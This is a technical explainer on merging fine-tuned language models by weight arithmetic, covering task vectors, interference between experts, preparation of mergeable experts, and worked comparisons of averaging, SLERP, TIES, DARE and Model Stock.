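# Merging fine-tuned language models to steer explanation quality, correctness and other attributes

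## What parameter merging is and why it can change behaviour

Parameter merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their parameters. The networks are copies of a single language model, each trained further with a different aim, such as correct answers, plain explanations or brevity. Merging computes a weighted sum of the corresponding parameters in each copy, producing one model of the same size as each copy. This step involves no training. The person merging the models chooses the coefficients in the sum, and changing them shifts the merged model's behaviour, sometimes smoothly and sometimes erratically.

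### Parameters, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine the probability it gives to each possible next piece of text. Pretraining starts with random values and adjusts them by training the model to predict a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training from the pretrained values on a smaller, chosen dataset. The base model is the shared starting point of all the models in a merge, and can be either a raw pretrained model or one that already follows instructions. An expert is a copy of the base model fine-tuned for one task, preference or attribute. An attribute is any measurable property of the output, such as correctness, length or tone.

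Many of the experts that matter for steering come from preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Both methods produce weights with the same shape as the base model's, so they can be merged.

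Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of compute, so people often train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. The base weights stay fixed, and training learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than one per cent as many. The product of the two thin matrices is the change the expert makes to the weight matrix, so adapters can be merged like any other update.

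### The task vector and the merged model

Write θ₀ for the parameters of the base model, strung out in one long list, and θᵢ for those of expert i. The task vector of the expert is the difference:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

The merged model θₘ is the base plus a scaled sum of task vectors:

θₘ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

The numbers λᵢ are the merge coefficients. With one expert, a coefficient of 1 gives the expert, 0 gives the base, and a value in between adds only part of the expert's change to the base. A negative value moves the model away from what the expert was trained to do. In a uniform merge, all the coefficients are equal.

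Averaging the experts directly looks like a different operation. Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, write the two down side by side as alternatives. Substituting θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ into the average shows how they relate:

λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ

If the coefficients sum to one, the bracketed term is zero and the two formulas agree, so a weighted average is a special case of the task-vector formula. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), which presents a family of small models for finance and Thai, uses this identity. It divides the raw weights by their total so that they sum to one, then interprets the average as a weighted update to the base.

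If a parameter is 2.0 in the base model, 2.6 in expert A and 1.9 in expert B, the task vectors are +0.6 and −0.1. The plain average is 2.25, which is the base plus half of each task vector. Adding both in full to the base gives 2.5, and subtracting only B's from the base gives 2.1. Averaging cannot apply both task vectors at full strength or subtract one.

### Model soups and task arithmetic

Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for later work on merging. Practitioners often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the copy with the best validation score and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the copies' parameters instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times on the photo-classification benchmark ImageNet. The best single copy reached 80.38% accuracy, and the average of all 72 reached 79.97%.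 They also built a "greedy soup" by considering the copies from best to worst and adding each one only if the average did not get worse on held-out data. It combined five copies and reached 81.03%. On five test sets whose images differed from ImageNet's, both averages beat the best single copy by about three points. In smaller trials on text classification, the gains were slight and sometimes nil.

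The copies in a soup are all fine-tuned for the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* to combine copies fine-tuned for different tasks. They studied three operations: adding the vectors of several tasks to one base model, negating a vector, and analogy, which combines the vectors of three related tasks to improve performance on a fourth that has little or no data. They tested addition on eight image-classification tasks. Models built from two vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%.

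Forgetting by negation is the task-vector operation that points towards steering a model's behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs among a thousand samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The controls make this result convincing. Using a random vector of the same size changed nothing. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxicity only to 1.8% and raised perplexity more. Training the model directly to do badly on the toxic data removed the toxicity but made the model unusable.

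Ilharco and colleagues chose the scaling coefficient using held-out validation data and experimented only with models that shared a pretrained starting point, and later work has kept both practices.

Developers also use merging to build production models, but the models they merge can be checkpoints from one pretraining run. The released base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a merge of the last six checkpoints, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also uses a merged checkpoint as its base.

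### Why the average of two networks is not rubbish

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks produces a useless network. One reason is that the units inside a layer have no fixed order. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders, in which case averaging combines units with unrelated roles. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning from a common base avoids this problem because each unit keeps its role from pretraining.

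The case where merging works well is usually described as linear mode connectivity. To test for it, we measure the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) along the straight line between two sets of weights, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, from α = 0 to α = 1. The two models are linearly connected if the loss on the line never rises more than a small tolerance above the loss at the worse endpoint. Any rise above that endpoint is called a loss barrier.

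Shared training seems to remove the barriers between networks. In earlier experiments reviewed by Wortsman and colleagues, averaging two ImageNet networks that started from the same random values but saw the data in a different order gave accuracy no better than chance. Averaging worked once the two networks shared part of their training. When both were fine-tuned from one pretrained model, the models interpolated between them were at least as accurate as the original two. These results suggest that a wide basin of low loss surrounds the base model and contains the experts.

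This is only a tendency. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between copies of CLIP fine-tuned at high learning rates, and Lu and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that all the experts sit in one basin of every task's loss. Song and Zheng give a bound that depends on the distance between two models. The loss at their midpoint exceeds their average loss by at most (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K is an upper bound on the curvature. But this bound assumes that both models are near a minimum of the same loss, which fits a soup but not a merge of an expert in brevity with an expert in thoroughness.

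### When effects add, and the term that spoils it

A low-loss path means that the merged model still works, but steering also requires each task vector to keep its effect after merging. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), gives the clearest case. Suppose each expert takes exactly one step of gradient descent from the base on its full dataset. Its task vector is then minus the learning rate times the gradient of its loss at θ₀. Because gradients add, the sum of the task vectors equals one step of joint training on all the datasets. For longer training, this equality is only approximate.

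What happens further out shows up in a second-order expansion. Let L be any smooth loss that measures one attribute, g its gradient at the base, and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature. For two task vectors:

L(θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) ≈ L(θ₀) + λ₁gᵀτ₁ + λ₂gᵀτ₂ + ½λ₁²τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½λ₂²τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + λ₁λ₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂

Only the last term, λ₁λ₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂, involves both experts. Without this cross term, the effect of the merge would be the sum of the experts' separate effects. Halving both coefficients halves the gradient terms but quarters the cross term, so the effects of small updates are roughly additive.

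A one-parameter example shows how adding two experts together can cancel their gains. Let the loss be ½(θ − 1)², with the base model at 0 and both experts at the optimum, 1. Each expert lowers the loss from ½ to 0. Adding both updates in full puts the parameter at 2, where the loss is ½ again, because the cross term of +1 cancels the two reductions of ½. With coefficients of one half, the merged model lands on the optimum. The cross term can also be negative, in which case the merge lowers the loss by more than the two separate reductions combined. The derivation behind *DisTaC* (2025), a method for conditioning task vectors before a merge, also doesn't determine the sign of this term.

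Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) and speculated that this is why they interfere little with each other. Orthogonality may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the vectors won't interfere. In *When Are Nearby Experts Composable*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) derive an exact version of the cross term, an integral of τ₁ᵀHτ₂ over all the points between the base and the merge, where H is the Hessian. The Hessian mixes the vectors' coordinates, so τ₁ᵀHτ₂ can be large even when the vectors are orthogonal (τ₁ᵀτ₂ = 0).

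They also give an example in which the cross term is zero and the merge still fails. Let the score on task A be x − 2y and the score on task B be y − 2x. One expert increases x by a small amount, and the other increases y by the same amount. Their effects add exactly, but each expert loses twice as much on the other's task as it gains on its own, so the merged model scores below the base on both, however small the steps. So there are two things to check before a merge: whether the experts interact, and how each one affects the attributes it was not trained for.

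Ji and colleagues also measured how often this problem occurs. Their experts were randomly perturbed language models selected for good scores, so they are a stand-in for fine-tuned models. Across five models and 21 pairs of tasks, averaging the top expert for each task in a pair improved performance on both tasks over the base model in only 26.9% of trials.

### Is it just linearity?

If networks were close to linear in their weights around the base, that would explain additivity. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the base and adding the same eight task vectors. On the smallest model, the linear approximation averaged 57.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the real network and 48.4% for the base, so much of the real network's gain depended on its nonlinearity.

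"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space: Improved Editing of Pre-Trained Models" proposes a weaker condition called weight disentanglement, in which the merged model behaves on one task's inputs as if only that task's vector had been added. In CLIP, this held well near the base model's weights but broke down as the coefficients rose above 1. Networks with random weights did not have this property, so pretraining must create it.

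The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that tasks have separate inputs, such as photographs of cars and satellite images. But correctness, length and tone all apply to the same answer to the same question, so an expert in tone has no separate set of inputs. Weight disentanglement in this form therefore cannot explain why merging experts in different attributes would work, and only experiments can show whether it does.

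The effect of a task vector also depends on the model that receives it. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, added a fifth of one task's vector to a model already fine-tuned on another task, and compared the actual change in the outputs with a first-order forecast. For a CLIP model, the cosine similarity between the two (1 is perfect agreement in direction) was 0.95 when they computed the forecast at the receiving model, but 0.12 when they computed it at the base model. Most of this shift in the forecast's direction happened within about the first twenty steps of fine-tuning.

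Language models seem more forgiving, though the evidence is thin. In pilots with LoRA experts on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the figures were 0.92 at the receiving model and between 0.23 and 0.68 at the base. These pilots scored predictions on fixed text, and Hidekel and Raviv make no claim about free generation. The expansion around θ₀ helps explain why interference exists, but it is a poor predictor of what a given merge will do.

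### Outputs, prompts and activations

An ensemble also combines several models, but it runs every model on the input and averages their predictions. An ensemble of k models therefore needs k times as much computation per input as a merged model, which needs only as much as a single model. In the CLIP experiment of Wortsman and colleagues, an ensemble of all the copies scored 81.19% on ImageNet, slightly above the greedy soup, and the two tied on the shifted images. Ensembling improved calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, but souping did not.

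Prompting changes a model's input and leaves its weights alone. An instruction to be brief takes effect at once and is easy to remove, but its effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. Merging changes the weights, so the merged model needs no instruction, and users can adjust the strength of the change numerically through the merging coefficients, which is not possible with wording.

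The closest relative is activation steering. As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers, its activations. Steering adds a fixed vector v to that list at some layer, h′ = h + αv, while the model runs. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work out how this relates to task arithmetic. They treat the activations h′ of a merged model as a function of the input x and the merge coefficients, and expand around zero:

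h′(x, λ) ≈ h(x) + λ₁ ∂h′/∂λ₁ + … + λₙ ∂h′/∂λₙ

Each derivative is a direction in activation space, so to first order a merge is a sum of steering vectors. The error of this approximation grows with the square of the coefficients, at a rate set by the curvature of the activations, much as the cross term does in the loss. The derivatives also depend on the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for every prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average them over a sample of activations to get one fixed direction for each expert. These vectors controlled single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. A merge keeps the dependence on the input, so the same coefficient can change the activations a lot on one prompt and barely at all on another.

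## Preparing models that can be merged

Preparing an expert starts with choosing an attribute and a way to measure it, because training will push the model towards whatever scores well on that measure. "Good explanations" is too vague to train on. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a narrower attribute, the faithfulness of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Three of the paper's tests damage the reasoning, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with filler, and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. A large fall suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning. Another test rewords the start of the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged. The researchers also make the model unlearn the knowledge behind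 single steps and check whether its answer changes.

To build training data, Sun and colleagues sampled several chains of reasoning per question from the base model, scored them with one test and paired the best chain with the worst. They trained some experts on these pairs with DPO and others on only the best chains with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Across three models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, DPO raised faithfulness by an average of 0.020 and SFT by 0.013, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. The tests were too slow for reinforcement learning, which would have required scoring new answers throughout training.

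The gains did not always carry over from one test to another. Training on the inserted-mistake test made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases, so a "faithfulness" expert is an expert only in the test used to train it. Training also changed attributes it was not meant to change. On one of the question sets, accuracy rose by an average of 6.3% after DPO and 7.8% after SFT. A task vector carries these side effects into the merge, so it makes sense to score each expert on the other attributes too, and on at least one measure of the target attribute that was not used in training.

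### Where experts come from

Most experts are trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, or taken from a public repository, but a few methods derive a direction for a trait without training.

SFT is the easiest method because it needs only example answers, but the experts it produces seem to merge worst. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B experts on maths, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. They merged the experts in pairs using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. TIES trims the small entries of each task vector and keeps only the remaining entries whose sign agrees with the majority. DARE deletes entries at random and scales up the rest.

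Merging lowered the mean score of the reinforcement-learning experts by 7–17%, depending on the merging rule, and that of the SFT experts by 22–26%. (Ren and colleagues give 18–22% for SFT, but they divide by 61.5, while the five scores they list average 65.1.) On instruction following, TIES lowered the SFT expert's score from 63.9 to 47.5 and left the reinforcement-learning expert's at 90.0. Scores on logic puzzles fell for both kinds of expert, by 24–56% even with reinforcement learning.

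One reason is that reinforcement learning moves the weights less. For maths, the length of the task vector was 6.50 after SFT and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. It was only 2.36 after SFT on the model's own filtered answers, because text to which the model already assigns high probability produces small gradients. Reinforcement learning also multiplies each update by the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. The expected size of the advantage cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, that limit is 0.5 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 for one it gets right 99% of the time, so updates shrink as the model improves.

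The direction of a weight change matters as well as its length. Ren and colleagues moved an SFT expert's weights in a random direction by the same distance as a merge would, and its score barely changed, whereas merging clearly lowered it. Negative examples also helped. When they removed poorly rewarded answers from reinforcement learning, the experts were weaker and lost more performance when merged.

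All five tasks have answers that a program can check. An expert in tone or clarity would need a reward model with graded scores, and its updates might not fade in the same way. *Train4Merge* (2026) also reports smaller displacements for reinforcement learning than for SFT, though it combines experts by distilling them into a student model rather than merging their weights.

For DPO, Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation based on its gradient. At the start of training, each pair of answers to a prompt x pushes the weights in the direction

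β(∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x))

where π is the model's probability, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and β a scaling constant. Where the two answers share words, especially at the beginning, their contributions cancel. In five models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in this vector were near zero, compared with 4–20% for SFT.

On GPT-2, Sasaki and Sato measured interference as the inner product of one task's update direction with another task's average gradient, and found it 11 to 35 times smaller under DPO than under SFT. This ratio may overstate DPO's advantage, since the DPO gradient includes β, usually well below 1, and the SFT gradient doesn't. But the overlap between each task's most active 1% of parameters, which does not depend on scale, was also lower under DPO (11–25%) than under SFT (49–68%). Merging a helpfulness expert with a harmlessness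 expert on GPT-2 Medium also reduced performance on the two tasks less with DPO (by 0.027 and 0.026) than with SFT (by 0.110 and 0.102).

The cancellation depends on words that the two answers share, and Sasaki and Sato expect it to weaken or vanish when the answers have nothing in common. This is a reason to build pairs that differ in the attribute and little else.

Public checkpoints save the work of training, but their history is often unclear. For *MergeBench*, a benchmark of merging methods, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained 40 experts of their own because public models varied too much in quality and documentation. Some skills also had few good public models, and many models mixed several skills, which makes it hard to tell what a merge has combined. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) found that six of the seven destructive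 merges in their tests combined public models, although most merges of public models were harmless.

### Same architecture, same base

Merging combines the weights at each position in a matrix, so every matrix must have the same shape in all the models, and each position must play the same role. Models from the same family may not meet these requirements. A language model's tokenizer splits text into pieces, and each piece has its own row in a table of weights. If one developer adds pieces to the tokenizer, the rows no longer match. Training for long documents often changes how a model encodes word positions, so He and colleagues left long-document tasks out of their benchmark. They also cite CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which are both derived from Llama 2 but perform much worse once merged.

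A shared base matters because it keeps the units lined up and tends to keep the experts in one low-loss basin. It is also easy to subtract the wrong base. Suppose an expert started from the instruction-following version of a model, θ_inst, but the person merging subtracts the raw pretrained version, θ_raw:

θᵢ − θ_raw = (θᵢ − θ_inst) + (θ_inst − θ_raw)

The resulting vector contains all the instruction tuning as well as the expert's own change. Adding three such vectors in full to the raw model applies the instruction tuning three times.

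LoRA adapters have a trap of their own. If B and A are an adapter's two thin matrices, adding those of two adapters separately gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and nobody trained the last two terms. The safe order is to multiply first and add afterwards.

### Which experts survive a merge

Experts that meet these conditions still differ in how well they survive. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, define the mergeability of an update as its average performance after merging with randomly chosen partners:

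S(τ) = E[f(θ₀ + M(τ, τ₁, …, τₘ))]

Here M is the merging rule, τ₁ to τₘ are the partners, and f scores the merged model on the task that τ was trained for.

Their main experiment uses LoRA adapters that each add a single fact to a model. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, in multiple-choice form. The model got 1,107 right. For each of the other 824, they trained an adapter on Wikipedia text about the entity in the question, and 639 of these adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each successful adapter with 50 random others using KnOTS, which aligns adapters before combining them, and repeated this with several random draws. An adapter's score was the share of its merges that still gave the right answer. Far more adapters scored very high or very low than would be expected by chance.

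The best predictor of how well an adapter survived merging was how small the gap had been between the base model's probabilities for its most probable answer and the correct one. The size of the update was almost useless as a predictor (a rank correlation of 0.10), as were the length of the training text and its probability under the base model. Rahamim and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole tasks. Among 81 Mistral-7B adapters that each reached at least 99% accuracy alone, those for tasks the base model already did well scored higher after merging. The adapters that survived worst, however, had unusually large updates.

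The result for whole tasks is weaker than it looks because it is scored by accuracy after merging. A task on which the base model already gets 90% will score well even if the merge removes the adapter's effect entirely. The PopQA result avoids this problem because the base model got every question wrong, but when the gap is small, only a little of the adapter's effect has to survive to change the answer. Both results suggest that merging preserves new abilities less well than it preserves small shifts towards things the base model almost does already. This fits with the finding by He and colleagues that merging works better on stronger base models.

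Mergeability seemed to be a property of the adapter itself, since adapters with perfect scores kept them almost regardless of their partners' scores. But the ranking emerged only in large merges and disappeared with about five adapters. Merges for steering usually combine only a few experts, so the score may be of little use for them. The link between mergeability and the base model's knowledge also disappeared when Rahamim and colleagues merged the adapters by plain averaging, which left nearly all of them with a score of 0 or 1.

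They also tried giving larger coefficients to adapters for tasks on which the base model was weaker. In one trial with four tasks, more an illustration than a test, the merged model kept more of the gains on the two weak tasks and lost little or nothing on the two strong ones.

### Training for longer

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found that training experts for longer can make them more accurate individually but less accurate when merged. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, on seven language tasks and CLIP on eight image tasks, for 2 to 2,048 steps, and merged experts trained for equal times. As training increased from 256 to 2,048 steps, the average accuracy of the T5 experts rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, while that of their task-arithmetic merge fell from 73.7% to 70.1%. They retuned the merge coefficient for every merge,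 so larger task vectors alone cannot explain the fall.

LoRA adapters did worse, with TIES merges falling 9.9 points from their peak for T5 and more than 16 for CLIP. Higher-rank adapters lost less. The one exception was plain averaging of fully fine-tuned T5 and CLIP models, which long training did not hurt, but these merges were poor throughout.

Horoi and colleagues trace the damage to a few hard examples. In the image tasks, the hardest tenth of the training data accounted for over half of the loss remaining after the first 100 steps. To measure memorisation, they trained 40 models per dataset, left out random subsets of 300 chosen examples, and compared confidence on each example between models that had trained on it and models that had not. The difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for hard examples, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. Conflicts between task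 vectors grew over the same period, and over half of the examples that merging made the model forget came from the hardest 30%.

This fits their account but doesn't quite prove it, because hard examples are probably the first that a model forgets under any disturbance, whether or not memorising them caused it. Removing the hardest examples from training also made the merges worse, so the examples are useful. The harm seems to come from the long final stretch of training spent fitting them.

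Stopping training earlier worked well. Horoi and colleagues ended training for each T5 expert once its validation accuracy stopped improving, after 485 steps on average. The experts scored 82.3%, about the same as after 2,048 steps, and merging them with task arithmetic produced a model that scored 75.0%.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) of Amazon Web Services reached a different conclusion for some merging rules. They trained LoRA experts in maths, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They saved each expert at eight training durations, from 0.25 to 5 times the duration that gave the lowest validation loss. Plain averaging did best with undertrained experts and had lost 14–23 points by the longest duration. TIES did best with experts trained for 1.5–3 times the lowest-loss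 duration on the two smaller models and 3–5 times on the largest. Its best merges beat its merges of lowest-loss experts by 2.5–8.7 points. Task arithmetic fell between the two.

Refusals of harmful requests mostly followed the same pattern. In the largest model, TIES merges refused 53.5% of harmful requests when training stopped at the lowest loss and 68.5% when it ran three times as long. But in the middle-sized model, the rate fell from 36.0% to 16.5%.

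Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that long training makes each expert more accurate on its own task but also noisier, and that TIES filters out the noise before combining the experts.

The two studies agree that long training harms plain averages of LoRA adapters. They disagree about TIES, which long training harmed most in one study and helped most in the other. To explain the difference, Kozodoi and colleagues point to their larger decoder-only models, higher adapter rank (16 against 8) and constant learning rate. The learning rate explanation is unconvincing because Horoi and colleagues also kept it constant for T5. In Horoi and colleagues' tests, higher rank reduced the harm but did not turn it into a gain.

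Tuning may matter more, because Horoi and colleagues retuned TIES at every duration and kept 10–30% of each task vector, while Kozodoi and colleagues always kept half and describe a coefficient search only for task arithmetic. With a fixed coefficient, a briefly trained expert may contribute too little to the merged model, and further training would make up for that. Settling this would require a rerun with retuned coefficients.

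Neither study merged models fine-tuned for tone, length or faithfulness, so it is unknown how far either result applies to steering. Long training still carries a general risk, because it raises Lee and colleagues' interference score, which is computed from the weights before merging. The score grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and faster at a higher learning rate.

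### Choosing a checkpoint

Because the evidence on duration conflicts, the sensible course is to save several checkpoints and let the merge decide.

1. Write down the exact base model and tokenizer, and check that every matrix in every expert has the same shape.
2. Save each expert when its validation score levels off, and also at about half and twice that point. If there is room for only one checkpoint, keep the one at the levelling-off point, which Horoi and colleagues think is probably enough.
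3. Score every checkpoint on its own attribute and on the others. Discard any that does not beat the base model on its own attribute or that does serious harm elsewhere.
4. Merge the experts with the intended rule, starting from the levelling-off point, and retune the coefficients each time. Try the earlier checkpoints next for plain averaging and task arithmetic, and both the earlier and the later ones for TIES.
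5. Move all the experts along together. With three experts and three checkpoints each, this takes 3 merges, while trying every combination takes 27.
6. Keep the set whose merged model scores best on held-out data, even if its experts are not the best individually.

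## Choosing the merging rule

A merging rule turns the experts' task vectors into a single update for the base model. The common choices are linear averaging, task arithmetic, SLERP, TIES, DARE and Model Stock. They differ in how large a step they take from the base and in what they do where the experts disagree. Two task vectors with four entries each are enough to show both:

τ₁ = (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.3)

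τ₂ = (−0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.1)

The two experts change the first entry in opposite directions. They change the second and fourth entries in the same direction, though both changes to the second are small. Only the second expert changes the third entry.

### Averaging and task arithmetic

Wortsman and colleagues averaged models so that they could use every copy from a fine-tuning search without running them all as an ensemble. The average of the two task vectors is (0.05, −0.1, 0.25, 0.2). The opposite changes to the first entry nearly cancel, which may be a fair compromise. Halving the third entry is harder to justify, because that entry didn't change in the first expert. This dilution gets worse with more experts, since averaging n of them keeps only 1/n of each update. If the task vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average is shorter than each of them by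 a factor of √n, so the average of twelve is only 29% as long as one expert's task vector.

Task arithmetic avoids the dilution by adding the task vectors and scaling the sum by a coefficient, λ, usually tuned on validation data. With λ = 1, the third entry keeps its full 0.5, but with λ = 1/n the result is the plain average again. Some software "normalises" the coefficients by dividing them by their total, so an experiment labelled task arithmetic may actually have used averaging.

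He et al. found that task arithmetic typically needed larger coefficients than averaging to outperform it on the experts' tasks, and that with these larger coefficients the merged model lost more of the base model's knowledge.

### SLERP

Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) was meant to prevent this shrinkage by moving along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. Song and Zheng give the formula:

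SLERP(θ₁, θ₂; α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the two vectors and α runs from 0 to 1. If both vectors have the same length, the interpolated vector keeps that length along the arc. The rule merges only two models at a time, and people usually apply it layer by layer.

Halfway along the arc, SLERP gives each model a coefficient of 1/(2 cos(Ω/2)), where Ω is the angle between the models' full weight vectors. This angle is tiny for two experts from the same base, because they share nearly all of their weights. At 2°, the coefficient is 0.5001, so SLERP is nearly identical to averaging. Song and Zheng report that SLERP preserves abilities better than averaging when the two models were fine-tuned on distant tasks, but they give no figures, and they expect the benefit to shrink when a low-loss straight line already connects the models.

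SLERP makes a real difference only when it operates on the task vectors. In the example, these are about 105° apart, so each gets a coefficient of 0.82, which is the same as task arithmetic with λ = 0.82. SLERP sets the coefficients from an angle, so task arithmetic can produce every model that SLERP can.

### TIES

TIES aims to reduce two kinds of interference that averaging does not address: small, noisy entries that dilute another expert's important ones, and entries with opposite signs that cancel each other. It has three steps.

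1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest entries by absolute size and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top half leaves (0.4, 0, 0, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0, 0.5, 0).
2. Elect signs. For each entry, choose the sign with the larger total size. For the first entry, 0.4 outweighs 0.3, so the sign is positive. The third and fourth are also positive.
3. Average what agrees. Drop every entry with the losing sign and average the remaining non-zero ones. The result is (0.4, 0, 0.5, 0.3).

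This step is about twice as long as the average (0.71 compared with 0.34) because each surviving entry comes from one expert and isn't averaged with any others. Some descriptions of TIES instead divide by the number of models, which gives (0.2, 0, 0.25, 0.15), with a length of 0.35. The same coefficient therefore produces steps of different sizes in different implementations.

The example also shows what TIES discards. Both experts lowered the second entry by 0.1, but trimming deleted the change because it was small in each. In the first entry, the first expert's change was only slightly larger, 0.4 to 0.3, yet TIES kept it and dropped the second expert's entirely. Dropping the smaller change makes sense if it is noise, but less sense when one expert was trained for brevity and the other for thoroughness, because someone merging them probably wants something in between.

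Sign elections can also make a merged entry jump after a small change in a merge coefficient, if the software applies the coefficients before the election. For example, raising the second expert's coefficient from 1.3 to 1.4 changes its first entry from −0.39 to −0.42. That now outweighs the opposing 0.4, so the merged entry flips from 0.4 to about −0.4. Applying the coefficients after the election avoids the flip.

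Longer task vectors also determine the sign of more entries in a TIES merge. In Ren and colleagues' maths experiment, the task vector was about eight times longer after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. If two such experts were merged with TIES, the longer vector would determine nearly every entry where their signs differ.

### DARE

DARE also assumes that much of a task vector is redundant, but it drops entries at random, each with probability p. It then divides the remaining entries by 1 − p to keep the expected value of every entry the same. The sparser task vectors are meant to conflict less often when merged.

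If p = 0.5 and a random draw keeps the first two entries of τ₁ and the last two of τ₂, the rescaled vectors are (0.8, −0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.0, 0.2), and their average is (0.4, −0.1, 0.5, 0.1). Another draw would give a different result, but the mean over many draws is the plain average of τ₁ and τ₂.

The second-order expansion of the loss gives a reason to doubt that DARE reduces interference when the merge simply adds the results. Write τ̃₁ and τ̃₂ for the task vectors after independent random deletion, and H for the Hessian as before. The expected cross term is

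E[τ̃₁ᵀHτ̃₂] = τ₁ᵀHτ₂

which is the same as before. Collisions become rarer, but the surviving entries are larger, and the two effects cancel exactly on average. Meanwhile, each expert's own curvature term grows:

E[τ̃ᵀHτ̃] = τᵀHτ + (p/(1 − p)) Σⱼ Hⱼⱼτⱼ²

At p = 0.9, the factor in front of the sum is 9. Where the curvature is positive, this term only raises the loss. The expansion holds only for small updates, and the argument doesn't apply when DARE is used as a first step before a rule such as TIES. Still, the argument fits the benchmark results below, in which DARE does worse than rules that choose entries by size.

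### Model Stock

Tuning a coefficient takes validation data. Model Stock computes the step from the angles between the checkpoints instead. With τ̄ for the average of N task vectors and θ for the typical angle between them, the rule is

θₘ = θ₀ + tτ̄, where t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

The formula makes sense if every task vector is a common part plus its own noise, which is at right angles to the common part and to the other vectors' noise. For vectors of equal length, cos θ is then the common part's share of the squared length, and t scales the average to bring it as close as possible to the common part. The result is the average (t = 1) when the vectors point the same way, and the base model (t = 0) when they are at right angles and so have no common part.

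This is reasonable for several training runs with the same aim. For experts in different attributes, it does the opposite of what is needed, because the part unique to a brevity expert is the brevity. In the worked example, the angle is more than 90° and t is −0.71, so the formula moves the model away from both experts.

| Rule | Merged update in the example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.05, −0.10, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.34 |
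| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (0.10, −0.20, 0.50, 0.40) | 0.68 |
| SLERP on task vectors, halfway | (0.08, −0.16, 0.41, 0.33) | 0.56 |
| TIES, dividing by agreeing experts | (0.40, 0, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.71 |
| TIES, dividing by all experts | (0.20, 0, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.35 |
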